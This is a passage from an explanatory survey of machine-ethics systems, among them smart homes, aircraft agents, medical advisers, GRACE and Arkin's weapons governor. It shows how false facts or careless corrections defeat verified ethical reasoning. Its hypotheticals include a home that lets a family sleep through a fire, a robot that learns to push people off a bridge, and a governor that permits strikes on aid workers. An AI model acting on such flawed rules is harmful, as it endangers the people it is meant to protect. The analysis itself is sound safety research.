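1. JUNO takes in new perceptions and drops old ones that no longer hold.
2. It infers further beliefs from its rules.
3. It rebuilds the model from the default and the contexts that apply.
4. It uses HERA to find the permissible actions and selects one, or does nothing if there are none.
5. It carries out the selected action.
6. It removes beliefs that the action has made obsolete, such as an obligation that it has met.

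HERA has therefore judged every action the home performs to be permissible, unless that action is "do nothing". In the fire, this exception left people in the house.

JUNO also infers some of its own intentions. The designers found that users had trouble stating the goals of each action because doing so required a good grasp of the causal rules. JUNO instead treats a consequence as an action's goal if the action causes it and it is one of the system's general goals. A false causal rule can therefore give the home wrong intentions as well as wrong predictions.

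### Games, television and Christmas presents

In the case study, the utilitarian home does nothing on a normal day, turns on the lights in the evening and evacuates the occupants in a fire. If the children are noisy and a parent wants to watch television or wrap presents, it turns on the games console to keep them quiet.

The Kantian home follows HERA's version of the rule against using people merely as means. A person counts as a means if the action achieves its goal through something that affects them, for better or worse. They count as an end if one of the action's goals benefits them. The children are a means here because the parent gets peace only if they play. The home may turn on the console if the parent wants to wrap presents, which benefits the children, but not if the parent wants to watch television, which doesn't. The children's enjoyment of the game doesn't change the verdict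 because it isn't one of the action's goals.

This verdict depends on one entry in the model, under which the children benefit when a parent wraps presents but not when a parent watches television. Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that people could dispute this entry. A family that thinks children benefit from a rested parent could change it, and the Kantian home would then also turn on the console when a parent watches television.

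The Kantian principle only rules out actions, so on an evening when the children are quiet, it gives no reason to prefer turning on the lights to evacuating the house. The designers therefore had the utilitarian reasoner choose among the actions that the Kantian one permitted.

*Moral Permissibility of Actions in Smart Home Systems* (Bentzen, Lindner and colleagues, 2018) gives an earlier version of the example, in which playing video games is bad for the child. The home can turn on the game, turn it on and remind the mother about the presents, or do nothing. The utilitarian principle selects the game alone, because the mother will watch her favorite show, which has a higher value than wrapping the presents. The Kantian principle selects the game with the reminder. Double effect selects doing nothing, because both other options use something bad for the child to get peace and quiet.

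In the 2021 version, games in the evening are good for the children, which would remove this double-effect objection. Whether an hour of games harms a child is partly a factual question, but the modelers simply chose an answer in both versions.

### What the proof about fire covers

Dennis and colleagues expect users to change the values over time. Trial and error may be good enough for setting values about screen time, but not for those about fires. The law and other people's interests may also limit what a user can choose. The designers therefore checked the home with AJPF, a model checker for programs whose decisions depend on explicit beliefs and goals. As *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) explains, AJPF examines the same code the agent will run in operation.

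The property they proved is:

□(B(fire) → ◇D(evacuate))

In this formula, □ means "always", ◇ "eventually", B "the agent believes" and D "the agent attempts". So whenever the agent believes that there is a fire, it will eventually attempt to evacuate the house. AJPF treated each condition in the guards and inference rules as either true or false and searched all possible sequences of these values. The property held for both the utilitarian and the Kantian home. The paper reports no such proof for double effect, and the home that did not evacuate would not have satisfied the property.

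The property is about belief, so it doesn't cover a fire that the home fails to detect. JUNO evaluates guards under the closed-world assumption, so it treats an undetected fire as no fire. The model then contains no danger, people count as safe where they are, and an evacuation has a cost of 1 and no benefit. The home would therefore do nothing, and the proved property would still be true.

It also covers only the attempt. If someone has locked the front door, the home can satisfy the property even though the family is still in the hall. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (2013) describes the same limit in a robot that lifts rubble off a trapped person. Its designers could prove that if the robot believes it knows where the person is, it will form an intention to free them. They could not prove that it would ever believe the person was free, because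 it might never perceive the area as clear.

A designer could partly address the locked-door problem by adding "the exit is clear" as a background fact in the rule for leaving. The model checker could then test the case in which the exit is blocked. In that case the utilitarian home would probably not attempt a hopeless evacuation, so the property would fail. The designer would learn that the home needs another action, such as calling the fire service.

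The word "eventually" sets no deadline. In *Formal Raising*, Drechsler and Plump (2026) sketch a stricter requirement that assistance follow a detected threat within one or two steps.

Missing contexts are harder to deal with, because the search combines only the conditions that somebody wrote down. If nobody thought of carbon monoxide, AJPF never examines a leak. The property may also be wrong for some fires. It requires an attempt to leave, but staying inside may be safer if the fire is in the stairwell of an apartment building.

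When a property fails, the model checker returns a counterexample, a sequence of events that leads to the failure. Suppose being safe counts +50, and tired parents change the value of being awake at night from −1 to −60. If evacuating wakes people, its total at night is now at most 50 − 60 = −10, so a utilitarian home would let them sleep through a fire. The change passes the consistency check because the fire context doesn't set a value for being awake. But a model checker would report a sequence in which night falls, a fire starts, and the home does nothing. The parents could then see which combination caused the problem without waiting for a real fire or having to understand the logic.

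Visitors, children and other adults also have to live with the values that one user sets. Dennis and colleagues ask who gets consulted, but JUNO has no procedure for deciding this. *A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making* (2026) proposes a procedure for shared homes, based on the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's view that an action is permissible if it follows principles that nobody affected could reasonably reject.

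### ETHAN and its labeled plans

Dennis, Fisher and others had earlier verified an ethical agent called ETHAN, which controls a simulated unmanned aircraft. ETHAN normally follows plans that comply with the rules of the air. If these run out or fail, it requests new ones from a planner. The planner lists the ethical concerns each new plan may violate, and ETHAN picks the plan whose violations are least serious.

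*Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, by Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, includes a scenario in which an aircraft's brakes fail on the runway. Rank 4 marks the most serious concern.

| Plan | Concerns on its list (rank) |
|---|---|
| Turn left | Damage to the aircraft itself (1), hitting runway lights (2) |
| Turn right | Damage to the aircraft itself (1), hitting a person (3) |
| Continue straight on | Hitting a manned aircraft (4) |

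ETHAN turns left. The planner doesn't work out these lists, because the designers wrote the plans and their labels by hand for each scenario.

In another scenario, an intruding aircraft approaches head-on. They used AJPF to prove that, in this scenario, if ETHAN's chosen plan violates a concern, every untried alternative violates one at least as serious. The search covered every order in which the plans might succeed or fail. Verifying each property took 21 to 25 seconds and involved 54 states. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* reports that verifying four properties in a larger study of the system took four days.

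If the planner omits the person on the right of the runway from its list, turning right seems to damage only the aircraft, so ETHAN turns right and may hit the person. The proved property still holds, because both alternatives list more serious concerns. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016) state this limit in *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems*, writing that the agent chooses the most ethical available plan "to the best of its beliefs".

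Model checking is better at catching errors in the ranking. The abridged code printed for the brake scenario has the ranks in reverse, with 1 for hitting a manned aircraft and 4 for damage to the aircraft itself. A program that followed this code would continue straight on. The aircraft in the paper turns left, so the reversal is probably a slip in the printed version. A property like those proved for the intruder scenario would catch the mistake, because it specifies the intended order separately. It allows a plan that risks hitting a manned aircraft only if every alternative carries the same risk. Continuing straight on would violate the property, because turning left doesn't carry that risk.

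ETHAN's designers assumed that they knew every context and that only one could apply at a time. JUNO drops the second assumption but still depends on the first.

### Which properties to check

In their 2024 paper, Dennis and Fisher argue that an explicit ethical reasoner needs further verification even if the people affected have read and approved its values. Their counterexample is the non-evacuating home, whose model is short and looks sensible. Its own designers missed the problem, and Dennis and Fisher think many people would have missed it too.

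They propose two broad kinds of property. The first is that the program applies its principle correctly, which often means always choosing the least unethical option. They had checked this for a robot that follows Isaac Asimov's fictional laws: don't let humans come to harm, obey orders, and protect yourself, in that order of priority. For each law and each pair of tasks, the model checker tried all three possibilities: the first task is better, the second is better, or they are equal. Whenever the robot chose a task that violated the third law, every alternative violated the first or second.

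The second kind checks whether the designers gave the program the right values, using scenarios with a known correct answer. The fire property is one example. In another, an aircraft making an emergency landing should choose a public road only if no empty field is available. Dennis's talk adds legal constraints and overriding safety concerns to the things to check. Dennis and Fisher suggest that a system that learns its users' values over time could repeat such tests after each change and warn people when one fails.

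Neither kind tests whether the background facts are true. In the landing example, the model checker varied which sites were available but always treated the road as empty, so the property would still hold if the road were full of cars.

Later work mostly has the same limit. Ghosh and Smith, in *Formal Analysis of Deontic Logic Model for Ethical Decisions* (2025), adapt ETHAN's aircraft example to a runway with up to 40 obstacles. Each check takes less than 0.12 seconds, but someone has already labeled the actions as obligatory, permissible or forbidden. Priya T.V. and Rao, in *Deontic Temporal Logic for Formal Verification of AI Ethics* (2025), combine the logic of obligation with the logic of time to check ethical requirements for whole systems.

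Drechsler and Plump's program, published in October 2026, compares actions by the most important property on which they differ. Protecting life has priority 100 and truthfulness 50, so the program ranks lying to an attacker about a person's location above telling the truth. Such a program would probably evacuate the burning home at night, because it has no rule about means and the cost of electricity would rank far below protecting life. When two actions tie, it reports that its values don't settle the matter, so that a person can decide. This seems safer than JUNO's silent default of doing nothing.

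But Drechsler and Plump's program also takes the description of each action as given, including whether the action endangers life. They compare this to hardware verification, in which errors in the model "remain outside the proof obligation". If the description of staying indoors omits the danger to life, the program has no basis for evacuating anyone.

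## Principles learned from cases that people describe and judge

In every system described so far, the designers wrote the principle themselves. The philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson and the computer scientist Michael Anderson instead built systems in which ethicists judge particular cases and a program works out a principle that fits the judgments. People still have to describe each case, so a mistaken description can distort the principle as well as a single verdict.

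### Scoring a refusal of treatment

Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006), in *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, describe MedEthEx, an adviser for one kind of medical dilemma, in which a competent adult patient has refused a treatment that a health worker recommended. The worker can try again to change the patient's mind or accept the refusal.

MedEthEx is based on the philosopher W. D. Ross's view that we have several duties, any of which can give way to a stronger one. Ross relied on intuition to decide which duty is stronger in a given case, and the program is meant to replace that intuition with a rule. Its three duties are preventing harm, improving the patient's life and respecting the patient's autonomy. A person scores each action on each duty, from −2 for seriously violating it to +2 for satisfying it most fully.

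A harm score of −2 means that the action will probably cause severe, preventable harm. On autonomy, trying again always gets −1. Accepting the patient's decision gets +2 if the worker believes it is fully autonomous, and +1 if not. A decision is fully autonomous only if the patient understands the situation, nobody is pressuring them, and pain, medication or irrational fear isn't driving the choice.

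Most of these scores, like the −100 for Ruth's allergic reaction, depend on facts as well as values, so a doctor who misreads a scan will enter the wrong number for harm.

Anderson and colleagues trained the program on four cases. The scores below are for harm, benefit and autonomy, in that order.

| What the patient refuses, and why | Try again | Accept | Preferred action |
|---|---|---|---|
| An antibiotic that would almost certainly save his life, because of a long-standing religious belief | +2, +2, −1 | −2, −2, +2 | accept |
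| Medication that might ease the symptoms of a virus, because of false rumors that it is unsafe | 0, +1, −1 | 0, −1, +1 | accept |
| Chemotherapy that would give him a few more months, because he has convinced himself that he has no cancer | +1, +1, −1 | −1, −1, +1 | try again |
| Simple surgery to remove a large growth on his face, because of what his doctor takes to be depression | 0, +2, −1 | 0, −2, +1 | try again |

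The program subtracts the scores of the worse action from those of the better one. For the antibiotic, this gives −4, −4 and +3. It also makes a negative example of each case by swapping the two actions. It then uses inductive logic programming, a kind of machine learning that looks for logical rules covering all the positive examples and none of the negative ones. From the four cases, it learned that one action is preferable to another if at least one of these conditions holds:

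- **A:** It is better on autonomy by at least 3.
- **B:** It is worse on harm by at most 1, on benefit by at most 3 and on autonomy by at most 1.
- **C:** It is better on harm by at least 1 and worse on autonomy by at most 2.
- **D:** It is better on benefit by at least 3 and worse on autonomy by at most 2.

Under the learned principle, the worker should try again if the patient's decision isn't fully autonomous and accepting it would lead to preventable harm or the loss of a large benefit. These conditions give an answer for all 18 possible cases of the dilemma. The answers for the 14 cases outside the training set are extrapolations, which Anderson and colleagues would revise if ethicists disagreed.

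### Changing one score by one point

When the man refuses the antibiotic, accepting his refusal is better on autonomy by 3, so condition A holds and the program ranks accepting higher, no matter how much harm will follow.

Now suppose a nurse comes to believe that the man's family is pressuring him, and so lowers the autonomy score for accepting from +2 to +1. The differences in favor of accepting are now −4, −4 and +2, which meet none of the conditions. The differences in favor of trying again are +4, +4 and −2, which meet condition C, so the program now ranks trying again above accepting.

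This is the right change if the family really is pressuring him. If the nurse has mistaken a sincere belief for pressure, the program will recommend challenging a decision that the worker should respect. Rechecking the harm and benefit scores would not prevent this mistake, because no change to them affects the answer while the autonomy score is +2.

The 18 cases form nine pairs that differ only in the autonomy score. Working through the conditions shows that the preferred action changes in seven of the nine. MedEthEx therefore depends heavily on someone's judgment of the patient's state of mind, which is probably harder to check than the effect of an antibiotic.

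A one-point error can also make the program contradict itself. In the virus case, suppose somebody enters −1 instead of 0 for the harm of accepting and leaves the score for trying again at 0. The differences in favor of accepting are −1, −2 and +2, which meet condition B. The differences in favor of trying again are +1, +2 and −2, which meet condition C. Each action is now preferable to the other. Similar errors have the same effect in the chemotherapy and surgery cases.

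None of the 18 intended cases has this problem, because their harm and benefit scores always mirror each other. If accepting will cause some harm, then trying again may prevent it, so a −1 for one action goes with a +1 for the other. An input form could rule out the contradiction by filling in the second score automatically. But the advice in the virus case would then be a clear "try again", which would be wrong if the medication only relieves symptoms.

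### When a training case has the wrong scores

MedEthEx started with a fixed list of duties. *GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) describes a more general program that builds the list during a dialogue with an ethicist. The ethicist enters a case, names its ethically relevant features, such as harm or respect for autonomy, and says how strongly each is present in each action. The program infers a duty to maximize a feature if the better action has more of it, or to minimize the feature if the better action has less.

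One GenEth example is a car that can take control from its driver. In the first case, an object is ahead and the driver moves into a clear lane, so the car should not interfere. GenEth starts with a principle that ranks all actions equally, then tightens it until it no longer fits the same case with the two actions swapped. After this case, an action is acceptable unless it shows the driver less respect than the alternative. In the second case, the driver keeps drifting out of the lane for no visible reason, and the ethicist wants the car to take over. GenEth adds a condition that makes an action preferable if it keeps the car in its lane better than the alternative. After six cases, the principle has five conditions, any of which is enough to make an action preferable.

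In one of these cases, the verdict can depend on a single background fact. A driver is speeding to get a passenger to a hospital, and the car detects the emergency from the hospital destination in its navigation system. The car should leave the driver alone. If the driver knows the way and never enters the destination, the car has no sign of an emergency and would presumably score both taking control and leaving the driver alone 0 for preventing harm. The learned principle then favors taking control, because that keeps the car within the speed limit. A nurse who is late for a shift at the same hospital could enter the destination and then speed without interference.

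An error in a training case can do more damage, because the program builds it into the principle. GenEth also learned a principle for refusals of treatment. If an ethicist wrongly believes that the virus medication prevents some harm, and scores trying again +1 and accepting the refusal −1 on the duty to prevent harm, the virus case has the same scores as the chemotherapy case but the opposite answer.

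GenEth would detect this contradiction. It would then look for a missing feature or a finer scale that would distinguish the two cases, because its method assumes that the ethicists judged both correctly. An ethicist could therefore add a new duty to the system when the actual mistake was in a fact about a drug.

If the chemotherapy case were not in the training set, there would be no contradiction to detect. The principle must fit its training cases, so the program would advise doctors to accept any refusal with these scores, including the chemotherapy patient's. Someone investigating this advice would find that the patient's scores were all correct and would have to trace the principle back to the virus case. GenEth makes this possible because it links each part of the principle to the cases behind it.

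The scores also leave out probability. JEREMY, an earlier program from the same team, applied Jeremy Bentham's utilitarianism and had users enter separately how pleasant each result would be and how likely it was. It counted "very likely" as 0.8 and "not very likely" as 0.2. MedEthEx takes only the combined score, so its users must decide how to rate a small risk of death. Anderson and Anderson treat probability as something that affects a feature's value, and leave other parts of the system to supply that value.

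### A comparison with five ethicists

Anderson and Anderson evaluated GenEth with what they call an Ethical Turing Test. They gave five ethicists 28 multiple-choice questions about dilemmas in four areas: reminding people to take medication, reconsidering a refused treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. They compared the ethicists' answers with the program's.

The ethicists agreed with the program in 123 of 140 answers, or 88%. Most of them agreed with it on every question, and all five agreed on 17 of the 28 questions. Most of the disagreement was about refused treatments.

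One of the five was the project's own ethicist, who agreed with the program every time. Without that person, agreement falls to 95 of 112 answers, or 85%. Also, 60% of the questions were training cases, for which the program was bound to give the answer it had learned. Those questions tested whether other ethicists agreed with the people who had judged the training cases, not whether the principle extends to new cases.

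The test didn't examine the scores separately from the principle. The questions were in ordinary language, such as "The driver is mildly exceeding the speed limit", and the report of the test doesn't indicate that the ethicists saw or assigned any numbers. The program takes numbers as input, so somebody had to translate each question into scores. Agreement with the ethicists suggests that the translation and the principle worked together, but a disagreement could come from either one.

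Anderson and Anderson expect agreement to improve if they reword the questions to bring out the ethical features more clearly. It might, but the questions would then describe more of the case for the people answering, and the test would be even weaker evidence of whether people can pick out the right features themselves. To test this directly, researchers could give the same stories to several doctors or drivers, ask each of them for scores, and count how often differences between the scores changed the preferred action.

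The questions supplied the facts, as in the tests of the ethical governor for autonomous weapons, so the 88% doesn't measure how often a car on a real road would do the right thing.

### The eldercare robot

The Andersons later used this method to control a robot for elderly people. The slides *Toward Ethical Autonomous Systems* (Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, 2017) describe a version of the robot with ten perceptions, including "low battery", "medication reminder time", "refused medication", "persistent immobility" and "ignored warning". These perceptions determine how each of the robot's six possible actions scores on seven duties. The slides give one complete set of scores. The table shows only four of the duties because all the actions score 0 on the other three, which are preventing harm, avoiding a lack of interaction and preventing immobility.

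| Action | Honor commitments | Stay ready | Do good | Respect autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charge the battery | −1 | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Remind | +1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Engage with the patient | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Warn | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Notify an overseer | −1 | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| Seek a task | −1 | −1 | +1 | 0 |

The learned principle compares the actions in pairs and sorts them into groups from best to worst. Actions in the same group are equally good, and the robot does one from the top group. In this case, it reminds the patient about the medication. *GenEth* explains that this design lets the principle govern everything the robot does, because even a choice such as staying awake or going to sleep has an ethical side, since it uses energy and wears out the machine. *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot* (2018) covers both a simulated and a physical version.

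If each perception is either present or absent, the robot can distinguish at most 2¹⁰ = 1,024 situations. A designer could list the action the robot chooses in each, and a nurse could read the list in a day or two. That would be a good way to find errors in the scores or the principle, but few of the other systems covered here are small enough to allow it.

Having only ten perceptions also limits what the robot can take into account. None of them records that a patient has already taken her pill. If her daughter gave it to her at breakfast, she will sensibly refuse another. The robot would register "refused medication" and presumably warn her, then notify the overseer. Every perception is accurate, and the nurse's list wouldn't reveal the problem because "refused medication, then warn" looks reasonable.

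### Learning reasons from corrections

The Andersons' ethicists judge cases before the machine acts, while more recent systems learn from corrections afterwards. Dargasz (2025), in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, adds a reasoning unit to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Dargasz objects that simply rewarding good behavior would tie the agent to consequentialism, since the reward depends only on results.

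In the main example, an agent has to carry a package across a narrow bridge. People sometimes stand on the bridge, where the agent might push them off, and sometimes fall into the water, where they will drown unless it rescues them. The reasoning unit holds two default rules, which apply unless a stronger rule overrides them:

- If a person is in the water, rescue them.
- If a person is on the bridge, don't push them off.

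The form of the rules comes from the philosopher John Horty's logic of reasons. The unit can also store which of two rules takes priority when the agent can't obey both. Other components then make the agent comply, for example by blocking any move that would push someone.

The agent learns these rules from a "moral judge", such as a group of people with a stake in the system, that watches what it does. If the agent walks past a drowning person, the judge tells it that the person in the water was a reason to attempt a rescue, and the reasoning unit adds the rule. The judge can teach the agent priorities in the same way.

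Dargasz built a prototype agent and tested it in simulated bridge worlds. The agent learned its rules from feedback and acted on the obligations it inferred from them. The tests also revealed limitations in both the architecture and the implementation. The feedback came from another rule-based program, so the experiments show that an agent can learn from an automated judge in a small simulated world, but not how it would fare with human judges who are tired or disagree with each other.

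Dargasz describes an agent that learns to put rescue first and therefore pushes one person off a bridge to save another from drowning. According to the thesis, the agent's reasoning is arguably "sound" and its action morally justifiable. A footnote explains that "sound" here means resting on valid normative reasons, rather than being a valid argument with true premises, as in logic. The difference matters if the agent mistakes a floating jacket for a drowning person. It would then apply the same rules and the same priority, and push a real person into dangerous water.

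### How GRACE turns a correction into a rule

*Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues, 2026) extends this approach to agents of almost any design, including language models. GRACE has three parts. A Moral Module uses explicit rules to determine which kinds of action are permissible. A Decision-Making Module, which contains the original agent, chooses a specific action. A Guard blocks that action if it doesn't belong to a permissible kind. A Moral Advisor, who can be a person, committee or other authority, corrects mistakes.

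Their example is a hypothetical AI therapist, though they stress that they are not endorsing the use of AI for therapy. The therapist starts with two rules, to protect private information and to follow patients' explicit wishes, and the second outranks the first. A depressed patient writes, "I'm going to the park and will hurt myself." The patient's location is private and the message contains no request, so only the privacy rule applies. Reporting the danger would reveal the location, so the therapist does nothing.

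The Moral Advisor's correction has three parts: what the agent did (nothing), what it should have done (report the risk) and why (the harm was foreseeable). The Moral Module then takes the following steps.

1. It checks whether it had permitted reporting the risk. It hadn't, so it treats its own rules as the source of the error and doesn't blame the other two modules.
2. It looks for a rule that links foreseeable harm to reporting. There isn't one, so it adds "if harm is foreseeable, report it".
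3. It ranks the new rule above every rule that applied in this case, which here means only the privacy rule.

The new rule covers any foreseeable harm, not just harm in parks, but the new priority ranks it only against rules that played a part in the earlier case. In the next example, the patient sends the same message and adds a request not to intervene. The rule about wishes now applies as well, and it has no ranking against the rule about harm because it played no part in the earlier case. The first correction therefore doesn't settle this case, and GRACE permits both reporting the danger and respecting the patient's wish, leaving the choice to the Decision-Making Module.

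The Guard also relies on facts. If the therapist decides to report the danger and dials a number, the Guard may block the call when the number isn't an emergency number. If the directory is outdated, the Guard could block the right call.

### Mistaken advisers and misread scenes

Jahn and colleagues acknowledge that the quality of the rules depends on the quality of the feedback. One can work out from their procedure what a bad correction would do.

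Suppose a patient writes that he is going to the park because his job is killing him. The adviser mistakes this for a suicide threat and says that the therapist should have reported it because the patient mentioned death. GRACE adds the rule "if a patient mentions death, report it" and ranks it above privacy. When the next patient, a widow, talks about her husband's funeral, the therapist reports her to the emergency services.

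If the adviser had given "the harm was foreseeable" as the reason, the verdict on the first patient would have been just as wrong, but the resulting rule would have been good and the widow would have kept her privacy. GRACE generalizes from the stated reason, so a careless reason can cause more trouble than a wrong verdict.

Undoing the mistake isn't straightforward. If the adviser now says that the therapist should have protected the widow's privacy, the same procedure requires the privacy rule to outrank the rule about death, but the earlier correction requires the reverse. GRACE's priorities form a strict ordering, which can't include both, so one correction must be discarded.

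A correct adviser can also make the rules worse if the agent has misread the scene. Suppose GRACE controls the robot on the bridge and already has both rules, with no priority between them. One person is standing on the bridge in front of the robot. Another has fallen into the water, but the robot's camera doesn't detect them, so the robot waits for the bridge to clear. The adviser, who can see the water, says that the robot should have attempted a rescue because somebody was drowning.

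The Moral Module finds that it had not listed rescue among the permitted kinds of action, so it revises its rules. The rule about rescue already exists, so the module can only change its priority. If it follows the published steps, it ranks rescue above every rule that applied, including the rule against pushing people off the bridge. The fault was in the camera, which still has the same blind spot, but the robot has now learned that it may push people into the river to reach someone who is drowning.

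Jahn and colleagues note that the adviser and the agent may observe different things, but they leave this out for clarity. A simple safeguard would be to check, before changing any rule, whether the agent had recorded the fact the adviser cites. If the robot had no record of anyone in the water, the correction should go to whoever maintains the camera.

There is little experimental evidence so far. Jahn and colleagues report two proof-of-concept implementations, one for reinforcement learning and one for language models, and are working on a full version. They plan to measure how reliably agents follow the rules and how much performance they lose, and to study whether the system can take advice from real human overseers. It would be worth deliberately giving some of those overseers false information.

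### Keeping to cases on which ethicists agree

The ethicists Aimee van Wynsberghe and Scott Robbins argued in 2018 that the usual reasons for building machines that make moral decisions are weak. The Andersons answer them in Poulsen, Byford and colleagues (2019), *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents*. They recommend keeping humans in the loop where people disagree about the ethics. They draw their principles from clear cases, in which applied ethicists agree on both the relevant features and the right action. Anyone who doubts a machine's choice can look up the cases behind it.

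*GenEth* had already taken the same position, that machines should not make decisions on which ethicists genuinely disagree. Anderson and Anderson expect agreement to be common, because people find it easier to agree on how machines should treat us than on how we should treat each other. Their test gives this some support, though it involved only five ethicists. The ethicists disagreed most about refused treatments, where the Andersons think a machine is less likely to act by itself.

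This restriction is sensible, but it mainly protects against moral disagreement. Ethicists would readily agree that a robot shouldn't pester a woman who has already taken her pill, but the robot pesters her anyway because it has no record that she took it. In the same collection of responses, the philosopher Alejandro Rosas writes that the designer is responsible when a machine behaves badly because of faulty reasoning about facts.

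The Andersons' method can nevertheless help find factual mistakes. When two people disagree about a case, GenEth can show whether they see different features, assign them different degrees or give them different weights. Two doctors who disagree about whether to press a cancer patient to accept chemotherapy might discover that they rank the duties the same way and differ only on how many months the treatment would add to the patient's life.

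## Robots that take their facts from sensors and simulation

The Andersons' ethicists described most of their cases by hand. A robot moving among people often has to act before anyone could do that, so several groups have built robots that get facts from sensors or from simulations of what will happen next. This prevents some human errors, since nobody has to type in where a person is standing. But people still choose the labels the sensors apply and write the assumptions behind the simulation. In most of the experiments, they also gave the robot the most important fact directly.

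### The ethical governor

The roboticist Ronald Arkin and colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology designed the ethical governor for armed robots. It stands between the program that proposes an attack and the hardware that would carry it out, and it works in four steps.

1. **Evidence:** It turns sensor readings and mission data into logical statements, such as "the target is within the kill zone" or "the target is near a cultural landmark". It rebuilds this list every time the robot proposes an attack.
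2. **Prohibitions:** It checks the laws of war and the rules for the mission. If any prohibition applies, it vetoes the attack.
3. **Obligations:** At least one rule must require the attack, such as "enemy convoys must be engaged". If none does, it vetoes the attack.
4. **Collateral damage:** It searches for the weapon and release position that would do the least harm to bystanders and buildings. If even that harm is too great for the military importance of the target, it vetoes the attack.

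Arkin's group tested the governor in a simulator. In one scenario, an unmanned aircraft finds enemy soldiers at a funeral, and the governor blocks the attack because a cemetery counts as a cultural landmark. In another, an enemy convoy is between a hospital, an apartment building and a taxi. The governor finds a weapon release position that spares both buildings, although it may kill the people in the taxi.

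The veto at the funeral depends on the cemetery being in the mission data. If it were missing, the prohibition would presumably not apply, and the robot could attack. A missing fact about an obligation prevents an attack instead, because the governor vetoes any attack that no rule requires. This default gives no protection when the missing fact is one that would prohibit the attack.

Changing the stored laws of war requires "two-key" permission. For facts about the target, the main safeguard is a certainty score that must exceed a threshold set before the mission. If the score is too low, the robot is not allowed to attack, though it could try to get a better look. This safeguard works only if the scores are accurate, and as Dennis and Fisher point out, the designers assumed that they would be.

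### A civilian convoy that passes every rule

Suppose the threshold is 0.90 and the recognition software labels three vehicles an enemy convoy with a certainty of 0.95, but the vehicles carry six aid workers. No protected building is nearby.

| Check | With the label "enemy convoy" | With the true description |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibition on attacking civilians | does not apply | applies |
| Obligation to engage enemy convoys | applies | does not apply |
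| Civilians expected to die | 0 | 6 |
| Verdict | permitted | vetoed |

One false label changes the results of all three checks. The collateral-damage step counts the six aid workers as enemy casualties, so it finds no harm to civilians and does not catch the error.

A high certainty score is also a poor guide to what share of attacks would hit the right people. Suppose 200 convoys pass through the area, 20 of them enemy and 180 civilian. The software recognizes 95% of the enemy convoys (19) and mistakes 5% of the civilian ones (9) for enemy convoys. If all 28 labels exceed the threshold and no other prohibition applies, the governor permits 28 attacks, nearly a third of them on civilians, and its records contain no rule violations.

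Dennis and Fisher also describe a governor that Arkin later worked on for a much gentler setting, the care of people with Parkinson's disease. These patients often lose control of their facial muscles, so their caregivers miss cues and the relationship can suffer. The governor monitors for signs of trouble, such as raised voices, and responds with a remark or gesture. It still has to interpret a raised voice correctly, since a caregiver might be speaking up because the patient is hard of hearing.

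### A robot that simulates what happens next

HERA's modelers wrote down the effects of each action in advance. In *Towards an ethical robot*, Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014) instead built a robot that predicts those effects with a simulator, which they call a consequence engine. For each action the robot could take next, the engine simulates the robot and the people around it, then scores the danger to each from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal).

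In their example, a robot and a person are both heading for a hole in the ground.

| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to person | Predicted result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead and left | 0 | 10 | The person falls in |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall in |
| Ahead and right | 4 | 4 | They collide at low speed |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | The person falls in |

Under the ethical rule, if the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot takes an action that is safe for itself. Otherwise it takes the action least dangerous for the person. Here it moves ahead and to the right, and the collision keeps the person out of the hole.

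Under this rule, false facts can make the robot fail to save the person or bump into her needlessly. Suppose the hole is missing from the simulator. The person's scores become 0, 0, 4 and 0, so the rule now excludes the collision, the only action that would have saved her. Or suppose the simulator includes the hole, but she has seen it and is about to turn away. The simulator still predicts a fall, so the robot bumps into her even though she was in no danger.

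Winfield and colleagues tested the design on small wheeled robots, one of which stood in for the person. The hole was a virtual square 60 centimeters wide. When the ethical robot was alone, it always avoided the hole. When the stand-in headed for the hole, the ethical robot always cut across its path, which triggered the stand-in's collision avoidance and turned it away.

The ethical robot's own sensors detected only obstacles at short range. An external camera system tracked the robots, and a laptop ran the simulator. The team told the robot where the hole was, as Winfield (2014) explains in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, a blog post about the trials. The trials therefore show that a robot given accurate positions can predict and prevent a fall in real time, but not that it could find the hole itself.

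### Two people to rescue

In the third trial, two robots headed for the hole at the same time. The ethical robot had time to save one of them, but it had no rule for choosing, partly because the team thought ethicists should write such a rule. Of the 33 runs, it saved one robot in 16, both in 3 and neither in 14.

Winfield used the videos to find out why the robot failed 14 times. The robot started toward one of the others, almost immediately registered the danger to the second, and changed course. It lost so much time switching between them that it was too late to save either. It succeeded when small differences in starting position and timing happened to put one robot in danger slightly earlier than the other.

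This failure can occur even when the positions are accurate and each change of course follows from the rule. The choices together are still worse than picking either robot at random and sticking with it. Checking each verdict separately would probably miss the problem.

The engine runs every half second and stores no record of its last choice. The robot can therefore dither, but the repeated runs also correct some factual errors. For example, the simulator assumes that the other robot will continue in a straight line at its present speed. It never quite does, but each run starts from its new position, so the error shrinks as the two robots approach each other. Repeated runs don't correct errors in the facts that designers supply. Winfield and colleagues programmed the world model in advance, so if someone moved the hole, the robot would go on avoiding its old location.

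### What the simulator assumes about people

A later robot from the same line of work has a more elaborate model of human behavior. Bremner, Dennis and colleagues, in *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, state its four assumptions:

- The person walks in a straight line to a goal.
- The goal is always an object in the room, namely the one closest to the line of travel.
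- The person does not know which objects are dangerous.
- The person avoids obstacles and stops within half a meter of the robot.

These assumptions fit the experiments, in which a second humanoid robot played the human, but they would fit a firefighter badly. She walks toward a fire because she knows it is dangerous, and the robot would step into her path to protect her. This would happen even if its camera tracked her perfectly and it correctly predicted where she was going. The error is in the third assumption, which no sensor reading can correct because the robot never tests it.

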